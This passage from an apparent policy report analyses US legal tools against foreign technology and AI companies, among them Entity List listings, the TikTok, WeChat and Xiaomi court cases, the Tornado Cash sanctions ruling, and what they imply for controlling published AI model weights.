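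Less is publicly known about which chips Zhipu uses. The company said it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also adapted GLM-5 to run on chips from seven Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. But running a finished model is much easier than training one, and Zhipu did not claim to have trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips. According to its prospectus, most of its research spending in 2024 went on computing services bought from other companies. In January 2026, Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing capacity.

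Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A person familiar with the project attributed the delay to American labs getting better at stopping Zhipu from training on their models' answers, and to new US restrictions on overseas data centers, which could push the launch into 2027. Neither cause resulted from the Entity List, but the second implies that Zhipu still relied on American chips abroad almost two years after BIS listed it. In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

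### The ownership rule and the trade truce

SenseTime's prospectus illustrated a general weakness of the Entity List. A listing applied only to the named company, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could often keep buying. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS counted indirect ownership and added together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed firm held 30% of a company and another held 20%, exports to that company required the same licenses as exports to its listed owners. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and apply for a license if they could not.

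The rule took effect at once and covered companies that BIS had never examined individually. One was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars. BIS had listed its Chinese parent, Wingtech, in December 2024. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about the company's management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production.

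On October 9, 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At the end of the month, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its new measures for a year. BIS suspended the ownership rule on November 10, six weeks after it took effect.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed a notice extending it until January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In matching moves, China extended its own suspensions by two months, both for export controls on 16 American organizations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and for trade and investment bans on 11 American companies (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S.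 firms*, 2026). Both Chinese announcements referred to the latest round of trade talks between the two countries.

BIS did not repeal the ownership rule, so the rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. BIS could introduce, suspend and extend the rule without first asking for comments. That makes the rule easy to trade away in negotiations, and leaves subsidiaries of listed firms unsure whether they will be able to buy American goods in two months.

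### The gap in new listings

BIS also stopped adding names to the Entity List. By July 2026 it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global (2026). The gap began around the time of the truce, which suggests that the administration was avoiding moves that would upset China.

The October 2025 additions included Chinese subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor. BIS said the subsidiaries had helped buyers obtain American components later found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. BIS let Arrow resume normal business about ten days later, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), a report on the suspension of the ownership rule. BIS can likewise list the foreign subsidiaries of American AI labs, even though section 744.11 protects the labs themselves from listing.

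On November 23, 2026, BIS announced the listing of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates AI data centers, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, but did not say that any had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The next day, Malaysia advised its data centers not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The Entity List restricts only the supply of items covered by the EAR, so Malaysia's advice made the listing considerably more severe.

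A week before the announcement, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of having protected Megaspeed. She wrote that it had resisted warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense departments for months (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026), and cited reports that it had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Treasury, State and Defense could in principle outvote Commerce on the End-User Review Committee, but if Cantwell's account is right, Commerce can still delay a listing that most of the other agencies want.

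### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In July 2026, senior American officials said that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions for distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

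In September, three American security agencies formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of industrial-scale distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

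Zhipu was already on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no listing over distillation had followed by mid-October. BIS listed seven firms in November, but none of the other five were among them. It listed one of the seven, Speedmatrix, for chip diversion but did not list Alibaba, for which Speedmatrix had reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

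The accusations would probably have met the low legal test for a listing, but a listing would have done little to stop distillation. According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies used proxy services to hide their identities and reach American models, in breach of the labs' terms of use. The labs' own defenses are a more direct remedy and have reportedly delayed Zhipu.

### Whether a listing halts a developer or slows it

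Huawei's high-end phone business after September 2020 is the best evidence that the Entity List can halt part of a company's business. Even there, BIS had to add the rules on foreign-made chips because the listing alone was not enough, and the effect lasted about three years. Huawei as a whole kept going because it had cash, a stockpile, a large home market and other lines of business.

No listed AI developer has stopped building models. Zhipu released its most capable models after BIS listed it, and iFlytek and SenseTime have built language models since they were listed. It is hard to show how much the listing slowed Zhipu, because other American rules have barred every Chinese company from buying the most advanced AI chips since 2022. The listing added restrictions on less advanced chips, software and other American goods. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not listed, have faced similar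 shortages of computing power.

There is better evidence that restrictions push companies toward Chinese suppliers. Huawei turned to SMIC, iFlytek turned to Huawei, and Zhipu adapted its models to seven brands of Chinese chip. China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years before these listings, so some of this would have happened anyway. The change is also incomplete, since Zhipu apparently relies on overseas data centers.

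A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips used in a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS avoids the question of whether renting a computer remotely counts as an export, because the rule controls the chips and what the data center does with them. BIS's announcement (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

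This general rule may slow Chinese developers more than listing them one by one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule, together with American labs' defenses against distillation, as a threat to methods Chinese companies have long relied on. Moonshot AI normally releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

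Losing American computing would therefore probably delay a foreign lab by months. That could matter a great deal in a long competition between countries. It would do little in a crisis lasting days or weeks, because the lab could keep using its finished models and the United States could not recall any weights the lab had published.

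## The emergency orders against TikTok, WeChat and Xiaomi

The Entity List limits what a company can buy, so President Trump could not use it to take Chinese apps off American phones. He used IEEPA instead. On August 6, 2020, he signed orders against TikTok, the video service of Beijing's ByteDance, and WeChat, the messaging and payment service of Shenzhen's Tencent. Judges blocked the rules that would have put the orders into effect. In March 2021, another judge blocked an IEEPA ban on investing in the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The app cases matter for AI because the judges had to decide whether an emergency order can shut down a service that mainly delivers information.

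### The orders and the Commerce Department's rules

The TikTok and WeChat orders both relied on an emergency that Trump had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology in American communications networks. In the TikTok order, *Executive Order 13942* (Federal Register, 2020), he warned that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain the location data and browsing histories that the app collected, and might use the app to censor content or spread disinformation. He gave much the same reasons in the WeChat order, *Addressing the Threat Posed by WeChat* (White House).

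Each order banned "transactions" with the app's owner after 45 days but left Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to decide which ones. He published his lists on September 18, two days before the deadline. The lists applied to the businesses that distributed the apps and kept them running.

| Banned service | Start date for TikTok | Start date for WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| App-store downloads and updates | September 27 | September 20 |
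| Hosting, content delivery and internet transit | November 12 | September 20 |
| Use of the app's code in other software | November 12 | September 20 |
| Payments through the app | Not on the list | September 20 |

People who kept using the apps would not have broken the law, but the apps would have worked badly or not at all. Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes". He staggered TikTok's dates because ByteDance was negotiating a sale. On August 14, Trump had separately used a law on foreign investment to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

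The app orders gave 45 days' warning, whereas the ZTE and Huawei restrictions had taken effect within a day. A group of WeChat users sued on August 21, four weeks before Ross specified which transactions were banned.

### WeChat's users and free speech

The plaintiffs in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) were individual and business users of WeChat and a nonprofit that users had formed to bring the suit. Tencent was not a plaintiff. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the rules nationwide on September 19, the day before they were due to take effect.

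WeChat had 19 million regular users in the United States. It was often their only way to reach people in China, which blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity with more than 400 clients, most of them elderly or with limited English. Her staff counseled clients through WeChat and stored their medical information there, and she knew of no way to move it to another service.

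Beeler found "serious questions" about whether the ban amounted to censorship or a prior restraint, meaning a government block on speech before it happens. Even a rule that ignores the content of speech must leave people other adequate ways to communicate and not burden much more speech than necessary. The government had considerable evidence about China's activities in general but little about WeChat. It also had obvious alternatives, such as barring the app from government devices.

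This was a limited win. In the federal courts of the western states, a judge can grant an injunction based on "serious questions", without finding that the plaintiffs will probably win, if they stand to suffer much more than the government. Beeler also declined to find, on the record before her, that the rules exceeded IEEPA. But Fortune (2020) quoted a law professor who expected the decision to survive an appeal, and in October the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction.

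### The Berman Amendment and the TikTok rulings

TikTok and a group of its creators won on the text of IEEPA. Section 1702(b) denies the president authority "to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" several kinds of activity. These include any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve "a transfer of anything of value", and the import or export of "information or informational materials", "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium ...". The statute's examples of such materials include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, but the list is not exhaustive.

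The exemption for personal communications dates from 1977. Congress added the one for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. It is called the Berman Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman, and lawyers often use the name for both exemptions. Congress widened the informational materials exemption in 1994 to cover newer media.

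The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, and that any effect on videos and messages was incidental. Two judges rejected this argument, using different tests.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania looked at the rules' effect. Three TikTok creators, each with between 1.8 million and 2.7 million followers, had sued because they would lose their audiences and income. Beetlestone reasoned that Congress added "indirectly" to the law in 1988 to stop the government from defending burdens on informational materials as incidental. The rules would keep more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with some 600 million people abroad, so she concluded that they regulated informational materials whatever their purpose. When the government warned that her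 reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress had already created one. On October 30, she blocked the rules due to start in November.

Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. He blocked the remaining restrictions on December 7 in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). Nichols agreed with the government that an order regulates information indirectly only if controlling information is one of its goals. The government could close a newspaper for smuggling drugs, for example, but could not cut off its ink and paper to stop it from printing propaganda. He found two goals in the documents that officials had relied on at the time: keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States. The Commerce Department had itself described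 the data as "text, images, video, and audio".

Nichols also applied the exemption for personal communications. The government argued that TikTok users' messages fell outside it because TikTok profits from them, so they involve a transfer of value. Nichols answered that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress plainly meant to protect. He therefore counted only value that passes between the people communicating.

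He also found a procedural fault. Ross's advisers had written that TikTok was an unacceptable risk "barring a complete divestiture", yet the ban would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold the app. He concluded that ignoring the obvious alternative of a sale was probably "arbitrary and capricious". TikTok could make this argument because its ban rested on IEEPA rather than export law.

Lawfare called Nichols's September ruling a "dress rehearsal" for the appeal, but no appeals court decided which test was right. President Biden revoked both orders on June 9, 2021 (Federal Register), and the government dropped its appeals. He also revoked *Executive Order 13971* (2021), which Trump had signed against eight more Chinese apps, including Alipay, two weeks before leaving office. The August 2020 order to sell TikTok remained in place, but the government did not enforce it.

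### Congress's TikTok law and the decision not to enforce it

Congress then passed a law that did not depend on IEEPA, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024. It named TikTok and ByteDance, and gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok. If ByteDance missed the deadline, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. With 170 million American users, the total could in theory have reached $850 billion.

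The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found the law justified by the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The law also allowed TikTok to keep operating under a different owner. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and that they owed substantial deference to the judgment of Congress and the executive.

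TikTok went offline in the United States late on January 18. Trump, who was to take office two days later, promised to delay enforcement, and the service was back by the next afternoon. On his first day in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended that instruction four times. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well under way. The attorney general also assured the affected companies in writing that they would face no liability.

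Apple and Google nevertheless kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February. The promise not to enforce the law could be withdrawn, and the potential fines were very large. The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each got 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The government thus had too little power over TikTok in 2020, and by 2025 it had more than it chose to use. Congress took almost four years after the first injunctions to pass its law, so it is unlikely to fill a similar legal gap during an AI crisis. The law also left the decision to the president, who for a year kept open a service that Congress had voted to close unless ByteDance sold it. A president could likewise keep a dangerous AI model running despite a statute written to shut it down.

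### Xiaomi and the loss of American capital

On January 14, 2021, the Defense Department put Xiaomi on its list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Congress had authorized the list in a defense law for fiscal year 1999, and the department first published one in June 2020. A listing became much more serious that November, when Trump signed an IEEPA order barring Americans from buying listed companies' publicly traded securities. He later amended the order to require Americans to sell their existing holdings within a year of a company's listing.

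The ban on Xiaomi was due to start on March 15. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) records the damage the listing did before then. By February 16, Xiaomi's shares had fallen 9.5%, a loss of about $10 billion, while those of similar companies rose. The index company FTSE Russell decided to drop the shares. Three large customers canceled plans or turned to other brands, two senior recruits declined job offers, and a finance executive resigned partly because he could no longer receive stock. American markets had supplied a third of the money Xiaomi raised in 2020, so it would have had to find about $1.5 billion elsewhere in 2021.

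The department made its case in a two-page memo that relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing in 5G and AI, which also have military uses, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award naming him an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the heads of a chili-sauce brand and an infant-formula company. The memo also misquoted the statute. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the government could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state.

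Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the ban on March 12. He acknowledged that courts defer strongly to the executive on national security, but found that the department had not connected its facts to its conclusion. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. He read "affiliated with" to mean under effective or common control, and found that Xiaomi did not meet that test. He was also troubled that the department's reasoning could cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and even American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

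Two days later, the Treasury confirmed that Americans could keep trading Xiaomi's shares, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*. The law-firm alert *DC District Court Blocks Xiaomi Designation As Communist China Military Company* warned that the ruling could weaken the government's other listings. In May, the Defense Department agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list instead of appealing.

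The government soon fixed these weaknesses. In June 2021 Biden rewrote the investment ban so that the Treasury chose the companies and could list those in surveillance technology on a separate ground. The Treasury used the new version against SenseTime six months later. Congress also replaced the Pentagon's list with one that has a broader definition, and in 2025 a judge of the same court upheld the listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai. Xiaomi's victory is therefore stronger evidence of a badly prepared case than of limits on the power.

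A similar investment ban could hurt a foreign frontier lab more than it hurt Xiaomi, which made a profit selling phones. Most labs spend far more than they earn and pay their researchers partly in stock. But SenseTime and Zhipu both raised money in Hong Kong despite American restrictions, and a lab with cash could keep training for months. The ban covered only Chinese companies, so banning investment in an American lab would require a new order.

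### Whether the exemption would protect an AI service

If a president used IEEPA to stop an AI company from serving customers across a border, the company would probably invoke the Berman Amendment. Its argument would start from the law's text, which protects commercial information in any format. A chatbot's answers are words, images and computer code, and sending them to a user in another country looks like exporting information. In the TikTok case, the government did not dispute that users' videos were informational materials.

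The main difficulty is that a chatbot writes each answer for one person. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer whose dealings with Iranian companies included marketing software to them. The court accepted a Treasury rule that denies protection to materials "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. In the creators' case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained that the appeals court was distinguishing mass-produced materials, which the Treasury may not regulate, from custom-made ones, which it may. A chatbot's answer to a detailed question is closer to custom-made material.

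The company would have two replies. Beetlestone asked whether the ban threatened the broad exchange of information that Congress wanted to protect, and declined to debate whether a TikTok video "exists" before someone uses the app. A ban on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users arguably would threaten that exchange. The Treasury rule is also easier to challenge than it was in 2011. Nichols thought it went beyond the statute, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

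The amendment also has an exception for exports that the government controls under certain other laws. Under the Treasury's definition in *31 CFR 536.306*, the exception applies to software that is controlled for export and not publicly available. This could cover a closed model's weights if BIS controlled them. It fits a model's answers less well, since users never receive the software. But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that regulators have neglected how export controls apply to what models produce, and Mayer Brown reads the June 2026 letter to Anthropic as possibly covering foreigners' remote access to outputs. The amendment may give the most protection to published weights, which are mass-produced and publicly available.

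The exemption for personal communications would help AI labs less. Nichols protected TikTok messages because no money passed between the people exchanging them. A paying chatbot user is communicating with the company's own system and paying that company. AI agents raise a further problem, since booking a flight or breaking into a network is an action, even if the agent does it by sending text.

The choice between the two judges' tests could decide a close case. Under Beetlestone's test, the company would stress how many people had lost access to information. The result under Nichols's test would depend largely on how officials explained the order. Controlling information would be one of their stated goals if they wrote that the model gives people instructions for making weapons, but the effect on information might count as incidental if they wrote that the company's revenue supports a foreign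 military. Officials who had read Nichols's opinion would know to give the second explanation.

Using export law would not entirely avoid the problem, because Congress carried the exemption over into ECRA. Under section 4813 of title 50, BIS may not use ECRA to restrict exports of items that section 1702(b) protects. A company could argue that an order breaching this limit was outside BIS's powers. The government would answer that the exception for controlled exports applies, though the exception's wording is awkward because it still refers to repealed parts of a 1979 law. A company could also argue that its software is not "property" under IEEPA, an argument that later succeeded for some of the Tornado Cash software.

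The exemption looks strong against an order that shuts down a general-purpose chatbot because of the content of its answers, but weak against a narrow restriction on a closed model that BIS already controls, especially if the stated danger is what the model can do. No appeals court has tested either view in a case about an AI service.

### Whether a model's users could sue

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can fix. WeChat's users had lost their own means of communication. TikTok's creators had lost audiences and income, which for one of them had been $5,000 to $10,000 per sponsored video. A software firm that builds its product on a particular model, or a researcher partway through a project with it, could describe a comparable loss. The creators' financial losses were irreparable because they could not have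 recovered damages from the government afterward, and this helped justify an injunction. An AI customer's financial losses would be irreparable for the same reason.

American users could also claim a First Amendment right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1965 in a case about foreign mail.

Winning an injunction would be harder than getting into court. The WeChat ruling relied on the lack of a real substitute, while someone who loses one AI model can usually switch to a competitor's within a day. The switch may be costly and the replacement may be worse, but that is a much smaller harm than a WeChat user being unable to reach their parents. The case would be stronger if an order covered several labs, or if the lost model could do something no other could.

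Causation could be a further obstacle for users who sue. Ross's rules targeted the services that kept TikTok and WeChat running for Americans, whereas an order that forbids only foreign access does not formally restrict American users. If the lab then shuts the model down for everyone, the government could say that this was the lab's choice. The users would answer that the lab had no other practical way to comply. A customer sued after the June 2026 export order.

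Timing favors the government too. Beeler ruled 29 days after the WeChat users sued, and her ruling came before the ban began only because the order had a 45-day delay. If an order took effect the same evening, users would be without the model for about a month even if a judge ruled that quickly.

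## Sanctions on the Tornado Cash software

In August 2022, the Treasury used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose central code nobody could change or switch off. TikTok, WeChat and Xiaomi, by contrast, each had an owner that could obey an order or challenge it in court. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply but never stopped. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable code was not "property", so the Treasury could not block it. The case is the nearest precedent for sanctions on an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

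### How the mixer worked

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. Anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can follow that person's payments. Tornado Cash was a "mixer", a service that makes payments harder to trace. A user paid a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), into a shared pool and kept a secret code. The user could later withdraw the same sum to a new address by proving that they knew a valid code, without revealing which deposit it matched. The more users a pool had, the harder it was to link a withdrawal to its deposit.

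The pools were "smart contracts", programs on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a payment. The developers uploaded them in 2019 and could change them at first. In 2020 they gave up that control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This made at least twenty Tornado Cash contracts, including the pools, impossible to change or remove.

People still ran other parts of the service, such as its website. Intermediaries called "relayers" paid the network fee for a withdrawal so that the new address needed no earlier history. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on some optional features but not on the pools.

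### The designation and the reaction

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, and Americans could no longer deal with any of them. In November it issued a new designation covering 53 Ethereum addresses.

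The announcement took the market by surprise. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the total value of TORN tokens fell about 60% within days, from a peak of $40 million the day before the announcement. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses. GitHub, which hosted the project's source code, removed it and suspended developers' accounts. It restored the code in September, after OFAC explained that Americans could still copy and discuss it.

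Dutch authorities arrested Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev within days of the designation, and a year later American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with money laundering and sanctions violations.

### The court's reasoning

Six users sued the Treasury in Texas. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A district judge ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. The users appealed but did not pursue their constitutional claims, so the appeal depended on whether Congress had authorized the sanctions.

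Judge Don Willett wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit. He began with the rule that IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign party has an interest. If the pools were not property, it would not matter who had an interest in them.

Because the statute does not define "property", Willett looked for its ordinary meaning. Following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on agency interpretations, he gave no special weight to the Treasury's view. Dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed IEEPA, described property as something a person can own, and ownership usually includes the right to keep others out. Nobody could own the pools, because nobody could change them, delete them or stop anyone from using them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. Willett concluded that the pools were not property and that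 OFAC had exceeded its powers.

The Treasury replied that its regulations had long defined property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", along with patents and copyrights. Willett answered that everything on that list is something a person can own. He also rejected each comparison to the software individually.

| The Treasury's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The pools are contracts. The developers made a standing offer, like the owner of a vending machine, and users accept it by making a deposit. | A contract needs two parties. The owner of a vending machine can unplug it, but nobody can unplug the pools. |
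| The pools are services. | A service involves human effort. The pools are tools that people use in providing one. |
| The pools resemble patents and copyrights because Tornado Cash profits from them. | The fees came from the changeable relayer system, not from the pools. Patents and copyrights also have owners. |

The ruling lets developers put a harmful service beyond IEEPA by giving up control of it. Willett acknowledged this problem and left it to Congress. The government still had some recourse in the meantime. An American who knowingly helped the Lazarus Group move its money would have broken the law, because the group was already on the blacklist and stolen ether is plainly property.

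### The delisting and the limits of the ruling

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. It removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court, and argued that this left nothing to decide. The Treasury read the ruling as covering only the unchangeable contracts, according to *A Whirlwind of Change*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. The users insisted on a judgment. On April 28, the district judge declared the designation unlawful, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports, and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

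The appeals ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) calls its formal effect narrow for that reason and because it protects only unchangeable smart contracts. A Florida judge had upheld the same sanctions in 2023 in a suit by the advocacy group Coin Center. After the delisting, both sides agreed that the Florida appeal was moot, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). The Eleventh Circuit then vacated the Florida ruling without deciding who was right, so no other appeals court has ruled on the question.

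Lawyers disagree about how far the Fifth Circuit's reasoning extends. Levy, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury – A Decision with Important Implications for Bitcoin*, argues that it prevents the government from banning Bitcoin under IEEPA. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says it would probably not protect many similar services, because the groups behind them keep some control over them.

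The Treasury went further than the appeals court's ruling required by also delisting the website. But it kept Semenov on the blacklist, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The developers thus remained exposed to sanctions and prosecution even though they had given up control of the code.

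### How far use fell

The sanctions were in force for more than two years before the appeals court rejected them, and they reduced use of Tornado Cash during that time. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell 74%, from 1,184 to 307, in data running to the end of 2023.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed three blockchains until June 2025. They report that use fell by more than 90% within a month on all three and did not clearly rebound after the delisting. Their figure for Ethereum probably overstates the lasting drop, because it compares later use with a baseline of more than 3,800 deposits a week. They count only about 202,000 deposits over the life of the Ethereum pools, so that baseline can only describe a busy period.

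Use of Tornado Cash never fell close to zero. In the first eight weeks of the sanctions, 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Only 75 of those addresses had deposited before, although some of the others may have belonged to earlier users. Much of this activity may have been legal, since most foreigners did not have to obey the ban.

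The two longer studies report different changes in the amount of money held in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that all but the largest Ethereum pool eventually held more than before the sanctions, while Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The results may differ partly because most of the money was in the largest pool.

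The companies that process Ethereum transactions responded differently to the sanctions. Ethermine, the miner that had handled the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them immediately. Others continued, and users could still get their transactions through. Some large firms stopped only after the district judge sided with the Treasury in August 2023, which suggests doubts about the law had encouraged them to continue. By then, two firms were assembling more than half of the batches that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

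Cristodaro and colleagues attribute the decline to wallet apps that disabled or flagged the service, network companies that refused to pass on transactions, and damage to its reputation. Each user who left also made the mixer less private for those who stayed. But the researchers had no comparable unsanctioned mixer to measure against, and they could not see how many users had moved to other services. The sanctions clearly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, but their effect on money laundering overall is much less certain.

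### Published model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control much as the developers of Tornado Cash did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer has while hosting a model, such as monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy, so it could not obey an order to recall the model.

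The court's reasoning about property would protect model weights less well than it protected the Tornado Cash pools. Everyone used the same pools on a shared ledger, and nobody could delete them. A downloaded model is a file on a particular computer, whose owner can delete the file or stop others from using it. Someone can therefore own each copy, even though nobody controls all of them.

The developer also usually claims copyright in the weights and licenses them to others. How far copyright protects numbers produced by training is unsettled, but the Treasury's definition of property includes copyrights, and Willett accepted that people own them. If a Chinese lab held the copyright, the Treasury could argue that the lab had an interest in every copy. An American user would reply that the lab had already given everyone permanent permission to use the model, and would probably also invoke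 IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. *Van Loon* does not settle this dispute, because the court never decided what counts as an "interest".

The government would do better to act against an American lab itself, before it publishes a model. The lab still has staff, servers and unreleased models, so it can obey an order not to publish the next one. BIS first put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in a January 2025 rule, which it later rescinded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the rescission left BIS's authority intact. BIS could therefore send a lab an is-informed letter covering unpublished weights, and uploading them publicly would arguably violate it.

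The lab could argue that the EAR do not cover published software, or that the letter restrained its speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The government would have to issue such an order before the upload, so it would need to know what the lab was about to publish. It might not learn this from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models, because open-weight models from American companies are exempt, as Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

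Sanctions would probably reduce the use of published weights less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash. Unlike a mixer, a model doesn't get worse as people stop using it. The weights are also, in *Van Loon*'s terms, a tool, which a holder with enough computing power can run without a public network or anyone else's cooperation.

Most people, however, lack the expensive hardware that the largest open-weight models need, so many use them through cloud companies. These companies have owners, bank accounts and lawyers, so they would probably drop a sanctioned model quickly, as GitHub dropped the Tornado Cash code. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

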